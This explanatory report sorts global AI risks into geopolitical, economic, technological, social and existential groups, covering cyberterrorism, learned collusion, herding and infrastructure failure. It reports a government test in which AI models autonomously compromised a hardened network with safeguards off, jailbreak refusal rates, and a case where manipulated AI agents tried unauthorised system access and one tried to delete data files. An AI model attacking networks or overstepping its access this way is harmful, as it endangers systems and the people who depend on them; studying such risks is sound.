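# Classifying global risks from widespread AI deployment: geopolitical, economic, technological, social and existential groups

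## What are the five groups, and what is a risk taxonomy for?

Global risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are possible events or conditions that AI would cause or worsen, and that would harm a significant share of the world's people, economic output or natural resources. These risks vary widely, so people who study or manage them usually sort them into groups. One common working scheme has five groups: geopolitical, economic, technological, social and existential.

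These examples show how threats are usually grouped. The geopolitical group includes AI-enabled cyberterrorism, in which people use AI to attack computer systems for political ends. The economic group includes financial manipulation, such as spreading machine-written rumours to move a share price. The technological group includes infrastructure fragility, the risk that power, water or communications networks fail when the software behind them fails. The social group includes distrust caused by deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made recordings or images of things that never happened. The existential group includes loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests in ways people cannot correct.

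Wordings vary from one user to the next, but each group has a fairly stable core.

| Group | Working definition | Usual example |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical | AI harms the security of states or the relations between them. | AI-enabled cyberterrorism |
| Economic | AI harms production, employment, prices or the financial system. | Financial manipulation |
| Technological | Technical systems that people depend on fail or become insecure. | Infrastructure fragility |
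| Social | AI wears away people's rights, or their trust in each other and in institutions. | Deepfake-driven distrust |
| Existential | Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of its potential. | Loss of control |

The five-group scheme has no known author or founding paper. It resembles the informal lists people draw up at the start of a workshop, and many similar schemes exist. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, has four groups of political risk: geopolitical pressures; malicious usage; environmental, social and ethical risks; and privacy and trust violations. It deliberately excludes rogue AI because it deals mainly with immediate risks. *AI risks taxonomy*, a personal essay, uses thirteen areas, including social, economic, political, infrastructure and existential, and acknowledges that many of the risks fall into several areas. *Global Perspectives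 of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, also has an existential group, which covers human extinction or the collapse of civilization, alongside environmental, ethical and information risks.

### Hazard, threat, harm, likelihood and severity

Hazard, threat and risk have different meanings, although people often use the words interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a thing or condition that can do damage, such as a loose stair carpet. A threat is a specific way harm could happen, such as someone carrying laundry tripping on the carpet and falling. The harm is the injury that results, such as a broken wrist. Likelihood is the chance of such a fall within a stated period, such as a year, and severity is how bad the harm would be, from a bruise to a fatal head injury. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so a household may reasonably worry more about a rare fatal fall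 than about a weekly stumble.

With deepfakes, the hazard is cheap software that makes convincing video. One threat is a series of forged clips that show election officials destroying ballots, and the harm is that voters stop believing the count. A criminal could use the same software to imitate a company's finance director on a video call and trick a clerk into sending money abroad. A scheme that sorted by hazard would keep the forged clips and the fraudulent call together. The five-group scheme would normally put the clips in the social group and the call in the economic group, because the harms differ.

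Likelihood and severity are hard to measure at world scale. In an early attempt, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), experts placed 23 risks in bands of likelihood over ten years, from below 1 percent to above 20 percent. They judged severity by economic loss, from $2 billion to more than $1 trillion, and by deaths, from 1,600 to more than a million. Most of the likelihoods were expert opinion, because only a few risks had enough data for actuarial methods (the statistics insurers use). Seven of the risks had no death estimate, so readers can compare a pandemic with a collapse in asset prices only by economic loss.

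The World Economic Forum now uses a simpler method. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), survey respondents scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. To gauge likelihood, it separately asked each respondent to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. A single severity scale lets readers compare any two risks, but each of the 1,105 people who scored severity had to decide privately how much lost output is as bad as a given number of deaths.

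*Severity likelihood heatmap*, from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes such judgments openly. It describes each level of severity separately for each type of harm. The second-highest level includes both a privacy breach that affects more than a million people and an authoritarian takeover. Some readers may disagree that these are equally bad, but they can see the comparison and dispute it.

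### What a taxonomy does

A taxonomy is a set of defined groups with a rule for deciding what goes into each. Without the rule, it is only a list of headings, and two people may put the same threat under different headings without either being wrong.

One use of a risk taxonomy is to find gaps in safety plans. *The AI risk repository*, which gathers existing AI risk frameworks into one database, argues that partly overlapping frameworks cause confusion and hide vulnerabilities. For example, AI developers' plans for reducing risk may cover relatively few of the risks. If a company lists its safety measures under agreed headings, readers can see which headings are empty. However, they cannot use this method to find risks that the taxonomy itself leaves out.

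Grouping risks also lets researchers count them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* counted 1,647 instances of existential risk in news coverage, about 3.5 percent of its total, and 2,926 of risks arising from AI governance. *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) used Google searches from 2004 to 2019 to track attention to each of the Forum's risk categories over time, and studied how attention to one category affected attention to the others. On average, spillovers between categories accounted for half of the variance in forecast errors six months ahead. This is evidence about public concern, but search data cannot show whether the dangers themselves spread from one category to another.

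Once someone has counted the risks, ranking them is easy, and most readers mainly remember the ranking. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, for example, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th of 33 risks over two years and 5th over ten.

The last use of a taxonomy is to assign responsibility. Governments have finance ministries, defence ministries and telecoms regulators, and a label such as "economic" or "geopolitical" suggests which of them should act. But a single office seldom has all the powers needed to deal with a large risk. In 2007 the World Economic Forum held that no one group could effectively mitigate most global risks. It proposed a "Country Risk Officer", modelled on a company's chief risk officer, who would review all of a country's risks and set priorities. The officer would still need a taxonomy to organise those risks, but could move work between departments when a threat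 fell under more than one heading.

Traditional logic sets two requirements for a sound classification. It should have one dividing principle, meaning that the sorter asks the same question of every item. Its groups should also be exclusive and exhaustive, so that every item fits exactly one group. Sorting books onto shelves marked "French", "novels" and "borrowed" breaks both rules. The labels refer to language, form and ownership, so a borrowed French novel belongs on all three shelves, and the owner's German cookbook belongs on none.

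The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* groups risks in a way that follows the rules more closely. Its causal taxonomy first sorts risks by whose decision or action causes them, using the categories human, AI system and "other". It separately classifies whether the outcome was intended and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The "other" group makes the set exhaustive, but a risk filed there may have an ambiguous cause or one that is neither human nor AI, and readers can't tell which from the label.

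Many useful schemes fall short of the classical standard, some deliberately. *TASRA* (2023), a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that several works had identified extinction-level and societal-scale risks from AI but few had attempted an exhaustive taxonomy. *Taxonomy to Regulation* presents its scheme as a prioritized list for policymakers, with room for more groups later. A short list of the most important risks can be more useful than a complete one to a reader with limited time, but a risk's absence from the list doesn't show that it is unimportant.

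The five groups do not fit the single-principle rule well. "Geopolitical", "economic" and "social" refer to parts of the world that would be harmed. "Technological" can also refer to such a part, the machines and networks people rely on, but it can instead refer to a cause, and every threat from AI has a technological cause. "Existential" describes how much humanity would lose and whether it could recover. The working definitions in the table limit "technological" to the failure of technical systems, which removes some of the ambiguity. "Existential" cannot be limited to one part of the world in the same way, because extinction would harm states, economies and societies at once.

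### The World Economic Forum's five categories

The World Economic Forum's list is the best-known published list that resembles the five-group scheme. The Forum has issued its *Global Risks Report* every year since 2006, and since at least the 2007 edition it has sorted the risks into economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological groups. The groups have stayed the same, but the risks in them have changed a good deal. The *Global Risks Report 2009* had 36 risks, some as specific as violence in Iraq. The 2012 edition covered 50 risks and drew on a survey of 469 experts, according to the Forum's page for the series. By 2019 the number had fallen to 30, in a list that *Small and Medium Enterprises and Global Risks*, a study of Turkish manufacturers, reproduces. The 2026 edition had 33.

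| Forum category | Risks in 2007 | Risks in 2019 | Risks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Environmental | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Geopolitical | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Societal | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Technological | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 23 | 30 | 33 |

The two technological risks of 2007 were a breakdown of critical information infrastructure and dangers from nanotechnology. The 2026 entries include cyber insecurity, online harms, and misinformation and disinformation. Some changes in the table reflect changes in the world, and some reflect editorial choice. The World Economic Forum has also moved risks between categories. It reclassified water crises as societal in 2015, according to its *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015). *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years* (Shine and Atkinson, 2025) reports that Samir Saran of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think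 tank, remarked at Davos in 2025 that the Forum's reports list inequality and lack of economic opportunity under societal risks, where another editor might have called them economic.

The *Global Risks Report 2026* defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would "negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant proportion". It also does not specify a cause, so a drought, a war and a faulty algorithm all qualify if they harm enough people, economic output or natural resources.

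Four of the Forum's five headings match the AI scheme, if "societal" and "social" count as the same. The fifth is "environmental" in the Forum's list and "existential" in the AI scheme. No known document shows that the AI scheme was adapted from the Forum's, and headings this broad are common. The UN's Global Risk Report, for instance, includes technological, societal, environmental and political risks.

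A scheme with no environmental group has no obvious place for the damage caused by the energy and materials AI consumes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* puts this damage in its own group, separate from the existential one. The Forum has no existential category. Its survey covers extreme outcomes in a question about the general outlook, where the gravest of five answers is "stormy", meaning that global catastrophic risks are looming. The survey repeated the question for each category, which kept the degree of danger separate from the kind of risk. A respondent could, for example, foresee a stormy technological future and a calm economic one.

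The two schemes also differ in scope. The Forum's categories cover risks from every source, and AI appears by name in a single technological entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The five-group scheme divides that entry among five headings. Even where the category names match, the schemes can classify similar risks differently. The Forum's 2026 list puts disruptions to critical infrastructure under economic risks and misinformation under technological ones, whereas users of the AI scheme normally classify infrastructure fragility as technological and deepfake-driven distrust as social. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) lists infrastructure among technological hazards, as the AI scheme does.

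AI also appears in these lists as something other than a risk. The Forum recognises "structural forces", long-term shifts that are not risks in themselves but can affect how fast and how far risks spread, and technological acceleration is one of them. The International Science Council likewise leaves AI out of its technological hazards and treats it as a "transformative process", under missing and underrepresented drivers of global risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks as well as adding a new category. If that is right, headings drawn up long before modern AI are a sensible place to start, because much of the threat from AI is that it could make existing problems worse.

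### Why widespread deployment matters

A single AI system is enough to cause some harms. A fraudster can use a voice-cloning program to rob a company, and a group with a capable enough model might break into a power station's computers. Other harms appear only when many people and institutions rely on AI at once.

The simplest way this can happen is through accumulation. *TASRA* counts harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale once they are sufficiently widespread. Suppose a program for screening loan applications wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound applicants. It would wrongly reject ten people a year at a lender with 1,000 such applicants, and a million across a banking system with 100 million, even though its error rate is the same.

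When several organizations rely on the same program, they can cause harm that adding up individual errors would miss. If three lenders use unrelated programs, each program might wrongly refuse 1 percent of sound applicants. If those errors are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three lenders has a one-in-a-million chance of being refused by all of them (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the lenders all use one of these programs and give it the same information, the chance is one in a hundred, because the program will make the same decision each time. Tests at any one lender would show a 1 percent error rate in both cases.

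Other harms come from the way AI systems and institutions act on each other. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes systemic risk as disruption or feedback loops that arise when people connect AI to other complex systems, such as markets, supply chains or politics. Civilization could drift in a direction nobody intended even if each AI system did what its makers wanted and each user behaved responsibly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists sources of systemic risk such as cumulative effects, gaps in knowledge caused by complexity, and uncertainty about who is responsible.

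Classifying risks by who caused the harm works well for a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning program. It works badly when thousands of firms in a market each make a defensible decision to rely on similar software, because every firm is slightly responsible. Classifying risks by what is harmed can still accommodate such a case, and an economist can measure the loss before anyone has agreed on whom to blame. But this approach is much less helpful to a regulator who has to decide which firm to contact first.

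## How do cyberterrorism and financial manipulation fit the geopolitical and economic groups?

Cyberterrorism, which threatens states, is the usual example of geopolitical risk from AI, and financial manipulation, which cheats markets, is the usual example of economic risk. Both labels can be hard to apply. Investigators need to know an attacker's motive before they can call an attack cyberterrorism, and they may not learn it for months. A distorted price normally counts as manipulation only if there is a manipulator, but trading programs can distort prices without one.

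### What counts as cyberterrorism

Many writers still start from the definition of cyberterrorism that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave to a US congressional committee in 2000. She defined it as an unlawful attack, or threat of attack, on computers, networks or the data in them, made to coerce or intimidate a government or its people for political or social ends. The attack must also cause violence, or at least enough harm to spread fear. A useful working version adds that the attacker is not a state.

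Whether a cyberattack counts as cyberterrorism depends on the attacker's motive. Someone who shuts down a hospital's computers may be a soldier following orders, a criminal who wants a ransom, or a militant who wants the government to release prisoners. Only the militant is a cyberterrorist, although the patients suffer equally in all three cases. In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, for money. The company closed its main pipeline for several days, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel, a result a terrorist might have wanted.

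Real attackers also cross the boundaries. Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government employees and gave them to Islamic State, which published them with threats. A US court sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison in 2016. The theft was ordinary hacking, but its use made it terrorism. States can also behave like criminals, as the FBI says North Korea did when it stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

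### How AI lowers the skill, time and cost of an attack

An attack on a well-run network used to require a team, because few people have all the necessary skills. The attackers have to find a way in, spread from one machine to others, stay unnoticed, and reach the systems that control their target. Failure at any stage usually ends the attempt, so a modest improvement at every stage greatly raises the chance of success. An amateur group with a 50 percent chance at each of six stages would complete about one attempt in 64. If an AI system raised its chance at each stage to 90 percent, the group would complete slightly more than half of its attempts (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This is only a rough guide because the stages of a real attack are not independent, but it shows why a model that is competent at every stage can help amateurs more than an expert in one.

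Time matters because defenders keep repairing their systems. A group that needs three months to exploit a weakness may find that its target fixed it in the second month. Cost matters because a group can make more attempts when each one is cheap, and a group that wants publicity can often accept any poorly defended target it finds.

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first. They gain less from the extra speed, though, because somebody still has to test each repair and install it on every affected machine.

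### The December 2026 network test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, has measured how far models can now carry out such an attack alone. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency.

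Zero Energy is the hardest of these test networks so far. Unlike the earlier ones, it had no weak path built in for models to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The institute's abstract for the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out the likely attacks in advance and planned defences against them.

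The institute tested three models from OpenAI, and Constantin gives the results.

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

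Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate of only 78 percent would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. Because of the setup error, it is unclear how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

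The safeguards matter most against a terrorist group that has only the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, and a patient attacker can keep trying. But a long attack needs many answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers risky. These protections would not help if someone stole the model, or if a developer released an equally capable one that anyone could download and run privately.

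GPT-6 Astra compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, but another outside evaluation gives a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite."

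The median cost of $168 per run covers the use of the model but not the people, equipment or preparation. At that price, a group with $10,000 could pay for 59 typical runs, so computing costs would no longer be a serious obstacle. The main obstacle would be access to an unrestricted model.

### What terrorists have done with AI so far

The publicly documented uses are far more modest, and many of them are propaganda. In March 2024, days after Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, supporters of the group circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Some attackers have used chatbots for research. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. US prosecutors said the following month that he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

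Neither case involved an attack on a computer network, let alone the takeover of a hardened company network in 15 hours. But these people had the models of 2024 and 2025, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The lack of AI-run attacks in earlier years therefore shows little about what a group could do with a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A better reason to doubt that a wave of cyberterrorism will follow is that guns and bombs reliably frighten people, whereas the public may take a network failure for an ordinary breakdown. Easier hacking does not change terrorists' preference for guns and bombs. Criminals profit from intrusions that nobody notices, so they have more reason than terrorists to adopt AI hacking tools early, and what they manage to do with them may be the more useful warning.

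### Why the threat sits in the geopolitical group, beside rivalry between states

Under the five-group scheme, geopolitical risks harm the security of states or the relations between them. Cyberterrorism harms state security almost by definition, because the attacker is trying to coerce a government. The attacker may also live in a country that will not arrest them, and then the victim needs diplomats and intelligence services as well as engineers.

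AI ties cyberterrorism more closely to relations between states because it makes attackers harder to identify. Governments have been able to treat a very sophisticated attack as a sign that another government was behind it. If states carry out nine such attacks for every one by a private group, that inference is right 90 percent of the time. If AI then lets private groups carry out ten times as many, there are ten private attacks for every nine by states, and the inference is right only 47 percent of the time. A government that still relied on it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

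The group's other main entry is rivalry between states over AI. The harm comes from a race in which each country cuts its own precautions for fear of falling behind, and it can occur without any particular system going wrong.

For example, two countries might each have built a military AI system that they can either test for a year or deploy now. Each country would most like to deploy while the other tests. Its second choice is for both to test, its third is for both to deploy, and its last is to test while the other deploys. Each country does better by deploying now, whatever its rival does, so both deploy untested systems even though each would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

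Whether real governments face this race depends mainly on whether they fear a rival's lead more than an accident with their own system. A government that fears the accident more will test anyway. Two countries that can check on each other may also agree to wait, although software is much harder to count than missiles. An inspector could not discover the race by examining one country's system, because the danger lies in how each government expects the other to behave.

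### The case for calling cyberterrorism technological

The best argument for moving cyberterrorism from the geopolitical group to the technological group is that when a network goes down, its operators rarely know who attacked them or why. They isolate the affected machines, restore the data and fix the weakness, and they would do the same whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign army or a militant. Similarly, the models in the Zero Energy test had no political cause, and their success is equally good evidence of what all three kinds of attacker could do.

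The World Economic Forum follows this logic in its 2026 list, which puts cyber insecurity among technological risks. If a government put only ideological attacks under geopolitics, three offices could end up studying the same weak network, each waiting to learn the attacker's motive before it knew whether the case was its responsibility. The technological group is therefore more practical for preventing attacks. Motive matters later, when the government decides whether to respond with an arrest, a sanction or a military strike.

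### Deliberate manipulation

Financial manipulation normally means misleading other traders about what an asset is worth, or about how many people want to buy or sell it. In one old method, the manipulator buys a cheap share, spreads a false rumour that the company has won a large contract, and sells when the price rises. AI makes the rumour more convincing and harder to trace. A person who writes 500 posts tends to repeat phrases, which helps investigators connect them, but a language model can write 500 in different voices and several languages. AI can also produce fake pictures, and a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved prices in May 2023.

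Spoofing uses false orders instead. A trader who wants to sell shares places large buy orders without intending to complete them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for precious metals and US government debt. A program that learns from its own profits might also arrive at spoofing by accident, if placing and cancelling orders was profitable.

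Most frauds of this sort are too small to be global risks. A rumour can double a company's share price without much effect on anyone who does not own the shares. Threats in the economic group should be able to damage whole markets, and learned collusion and herding are better candidates because they could happen wherever firms use similar programs.

### Collusion that trading programs learn

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could learn to stop competing with each other without being told to. They simulated a market with two such programs. In each round, the programs trade an asset that expires when the round ends, and both receive its true value in advance. A "noise trader" places random orders. A market maker, who sets the price and completes the trades, sees the combined orders from the programs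 and the noise trader but not who placed them. Other investors buy more when the price falls and less when it rises, whatever the news.

A program profits by buying an asset below its true value, but its own buying pushes the price up. In a small example that uses the paper's formulas but leaves out the random orders, the asset is worth 120 cents more than its usual price, and each share that either program buys raises the price by 1 cent.

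| What the programs do | Shares bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 each | $16.00 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 30 each | $18.00 each |
| One holds back and one cheats | 30 and 45 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

When both traders compete, they buy 80 shares in total, which raises the price by 80 cents and leaves a profit of 40 cents per share, or $32 altogether. When both hold back, they buy 60 shares and make 60 cents on each, or $36 altogether, so both earn more. But either can earn still more by cheating while the other holds back, so restraint will not last unless something discourages cheating.

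The researchers measured collusion by comparing profits with those two benchmarks:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the programs compete fully and 1 when they earn as much as a perfect cartel would. In the example, a profit of $17.50 each would give an index of 0.75.

Neither program begins with a strategy. Each uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for every trade it could make in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current true value, together with the price and true value from the round before. With the settings in the study, that makes 46,500 scores. After each round the program updates one of them:

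new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

At first the programs trade largely at random. Random trades gradually become rarer, until each program nearly always makes the trade with the highest score. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued every session until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. Sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

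In a market with little random trading, the collusion index averaged about 0.75, and the programs' profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. (The example gives almost the same figure, since $17.50 is 9.4 percent more than $16.)

The programs could not see each other's orders, but they could infer something about them from the last price, because heavy trading moves the price further. The researchers tested this by forcing one program to trade more heavily for a single round. That program's profit rose and the other's fell. In the next round both traded heavily, and both earned less than usual. This heavy trading worked as a punishment, which made cheating unprofitable. Economists had described the same pattern among human firms, calling it a "price-trigger strategy", long before these programs existed.

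To confirm the explanation, Dou and colleagues removed the previous round's price from the programs' inputs, and the collusion index fell to zero. This is the study's most persuasive result because it rules out that the programs were simply poor traders who happened to trade cautiously.

In markets with a lot of random trading, however, the programs did hold back because they had learned badly. The paper calls this "artificial stupidity". A heavy purchase that is profitable on average may still lose a lot of money the first few times a program tries it, because random orders push the price the wrong way. The trade's score drops, the program stops making that trade, and the score never recovers. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats a trade that did well and later results bring the inflated score back down. Both programs therefore end up avoiding heavy trades, and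 each profits because the other avoids them. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily in this market, the other did not react.

Collusion was strongest where random trading was either very low or very high, so a noisy market does not protect against it. In both cases, as collusion increased, traders found it harder to buy or sell without moving the price, and prices were further from true values. Collusion fell as the number of informed programs rose.

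Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while the study itself denies any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and the law tends to support it, since antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of a shared intention. Dou and colleagues also accept that some earlier research would not count "artificial stupidity" as collusion. But other traders get worse prices either way, and a scheme that sorts threats by their harm does not need to decide whether anyone is guilty. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, a discussion with two of the researchers, calls such trading "market manipulation" while noting that the AI does not intend to collude.

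The result may not hold outside a simulation. Real markets have many informed traders, none of whom knows an asset's true value for certain, and market conditions change long before anyone has traded a billion identical rounds. But hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones, and the result held under different learning settings. The experiment shows that programs can learn to collude without instructions to do so, but it does not estimate how often they collude in real markets or how much this costs investors.

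### Herding, and the Financial Stability Board's assessment

Herding is nearly the opposite of collusion. Colluding programs trade too cautiously on what they know, while herding firms all rush in the same direction. If many funds use similar models trained on similar data, most of them will sell at once when bad news arrives, and few will be left to buy.

The danger lies in the feedback. A fall in prices leads some firms to sell, which lowers prices again, which leads to more selling. If each fall of 1 percent causes sales that lower prices by a further fraction k of a percent, the eventual fall is:

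total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

When k is 0.5, an initial fall of 1 percent grows to 2 percent. At 0.8 it grows to 5 percent, and at 1 or above the selling continues until new buyers appear or the exchange stops trading. k is higher when firms use similar models, because fewer of them take the other side of a sale. Borrowed money also raises k, since lenders may demand repayment as prices drop.

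The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators on threats to the world's financial system. In November 2024 it included this tendency of firms to move together among the ways AI could make the system more fragile. More recently, it has emphasized other dangers. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. According to *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the most immediate concern about the newest models is their effect on cyber risk. Bailey also warned in the letter that investors' increased borrowing, high share prices, market concentration and optimism about AI could together amplify a future market fall.

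AI therefore appears in this assessment mainly as a weapon against banks and as an investment that buyers may have overpaid for. Neither risk is financial manipulation, the scheme's usual example of an economic risk, so a reader who took that example to represent the whole group would miss what worries the regulators most.

Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that the letter again listed AI among the risks to the global financial system, and that its safe adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. The FSB then published 12 voluntary practices for financial firms, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises. They include human oversight, regular testing, and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer's tests showed that people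 could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Practices like these are better suited to problems a firm can detect on its own, such as a badly behaved agent, than to collusion and herding. A firm that tested a colluding program would see unusually high profits and probably keep it. A firm whose model sold at the same moment as everybody else's might conclude that the model had reacted sensibly to bad news. Only someone who can see many firms' trades at once, such as a regulator or an exchange, is well placed to notice either pattern.

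The remedy in the August letter also depends on cooperation between countries. The Financial Stability Board (2026) says that Bailey wants authorities to support the safe release of AI models "on a global basis". A country that fears losing an AI race has a reason to wait for others to act first, so a geopolitical risk can block the remedy for an economic risk.

### Slower economic risks

Job loss and market concentration also belong in the economic group, but they build up over years and can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI could affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies. These figures include jobs in which AI could make workers more productive, so they are not forecasts of unemployment.

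The harm from job loss depends mostly on how quickly people find new work. If AI eliminates 2 percent of jobs each year and the displaced workers need six months to find new ones, about 1 percent of the workforce will be between jobs at any time because of AI. If they need two years, the figure is 4 percent. The number of jobs eliminated is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the harm. Job loss becomes a global risk if many countries lose jobs faster than their workers can find new ones, because the unemployed then spend less and governments collect less tax while paying more in benefits.

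Market concentration can mean that a few companies sell most of the AI that others depend on, which lets them raise prices and keep out competitors. It can also mean that a few companies make up a large share of the stock market's value. The two can occur together. If investors lose confidence in a few AI companies, pension funds that hold the whole market also lose money, even if their managers never chose to bet on AI.

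### The case for calling financial threats technological

The strongest argument for moving these threats out of the economic group is again that they fit the technological one better. When programs learn to collude, there is no manipulator for a regulator to fine. The collusion comes from how the programs learn, and in the low-noise market the researchers ended it by removing a single input. Programmers are better placed than economists to find such a fault, and an authority would need the power to inspect code to prevent it.

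The FSB's main concern supports the same move. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's August letter, in which he warns that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because the firms that supply technology to banks are "highly concentrated". An attack on one of those suppliers would cause a technological failure before it affected prices.

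Learned collusion is harder to reclassify as a technological risk, because that group covers systems that fail or become insecure, and the colluding programs did neither. Their designers built them to make a profit, and they made more than competition would have allowed. The other traders lost money, so there is good reason to keep learned collusion in the economic group if the scheme sorts risks by harm, even if the remedy is to change the software.

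## How do infrastructure fragility and deepfake distrust fit the technological and social groups?

Infrastructure fragility is the usual example of a technological risk, and distrust caused by deepfakes is the usual example of a social one. Both fit their groups better than learned collusion fits the technological group, since fragile networks fail and deepfakes affect what people believe. But networks often fail together because of how companies buy software, which is an economic matter, and doubts about recordings can endanger a government.

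### Dependence on a few suppliers

When a water company uses AI to schedule its pumps, the model probably runs in a data centre owned by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The water company then depends on that data centre and on its electricity and network connections, each of which relies on software that somebody else wrote. A few firms dominate the most important layers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models.

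Organizations that buy AI from different vendors can still share the same risk. A water company, a power company and a hospital might buy AI assistants from three vendors that all rent computers from the same cloud provider or use the same free software library. The customers may not know this, because vendors rarely publish a full list of what their products depend on.

A fault at a model's developer can also affect all its customers at once. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the service failures that made headlines in mid-November 2026, including one at Anthropic, where errors rose on the company's chat site, its coding tool and the interface that connects other firms' software to its models. A firm that had built its customer service on that interface could do little except wait or switch to another model.

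### Common-mode failure

Common-mode failure means that many systems fail together because they share a component. Suppose ten operators of power and water networks each have a 1 percent chance that their control software fails in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year (10 × 0.01), whether or not they use the same software, but all ten are much more likely to fail together if they do.

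| | Ten independent systems | One shared fault causes every failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one operator fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

Sharing makes years with any failure about ten times rarer, so the operators may go decades without one and conclude that their system is safe. But when a failure does happen, it affects all of them at once. That is usually worse than ten separate failures, in which operators that are still working can lend engineers or supplies to the one that is not.

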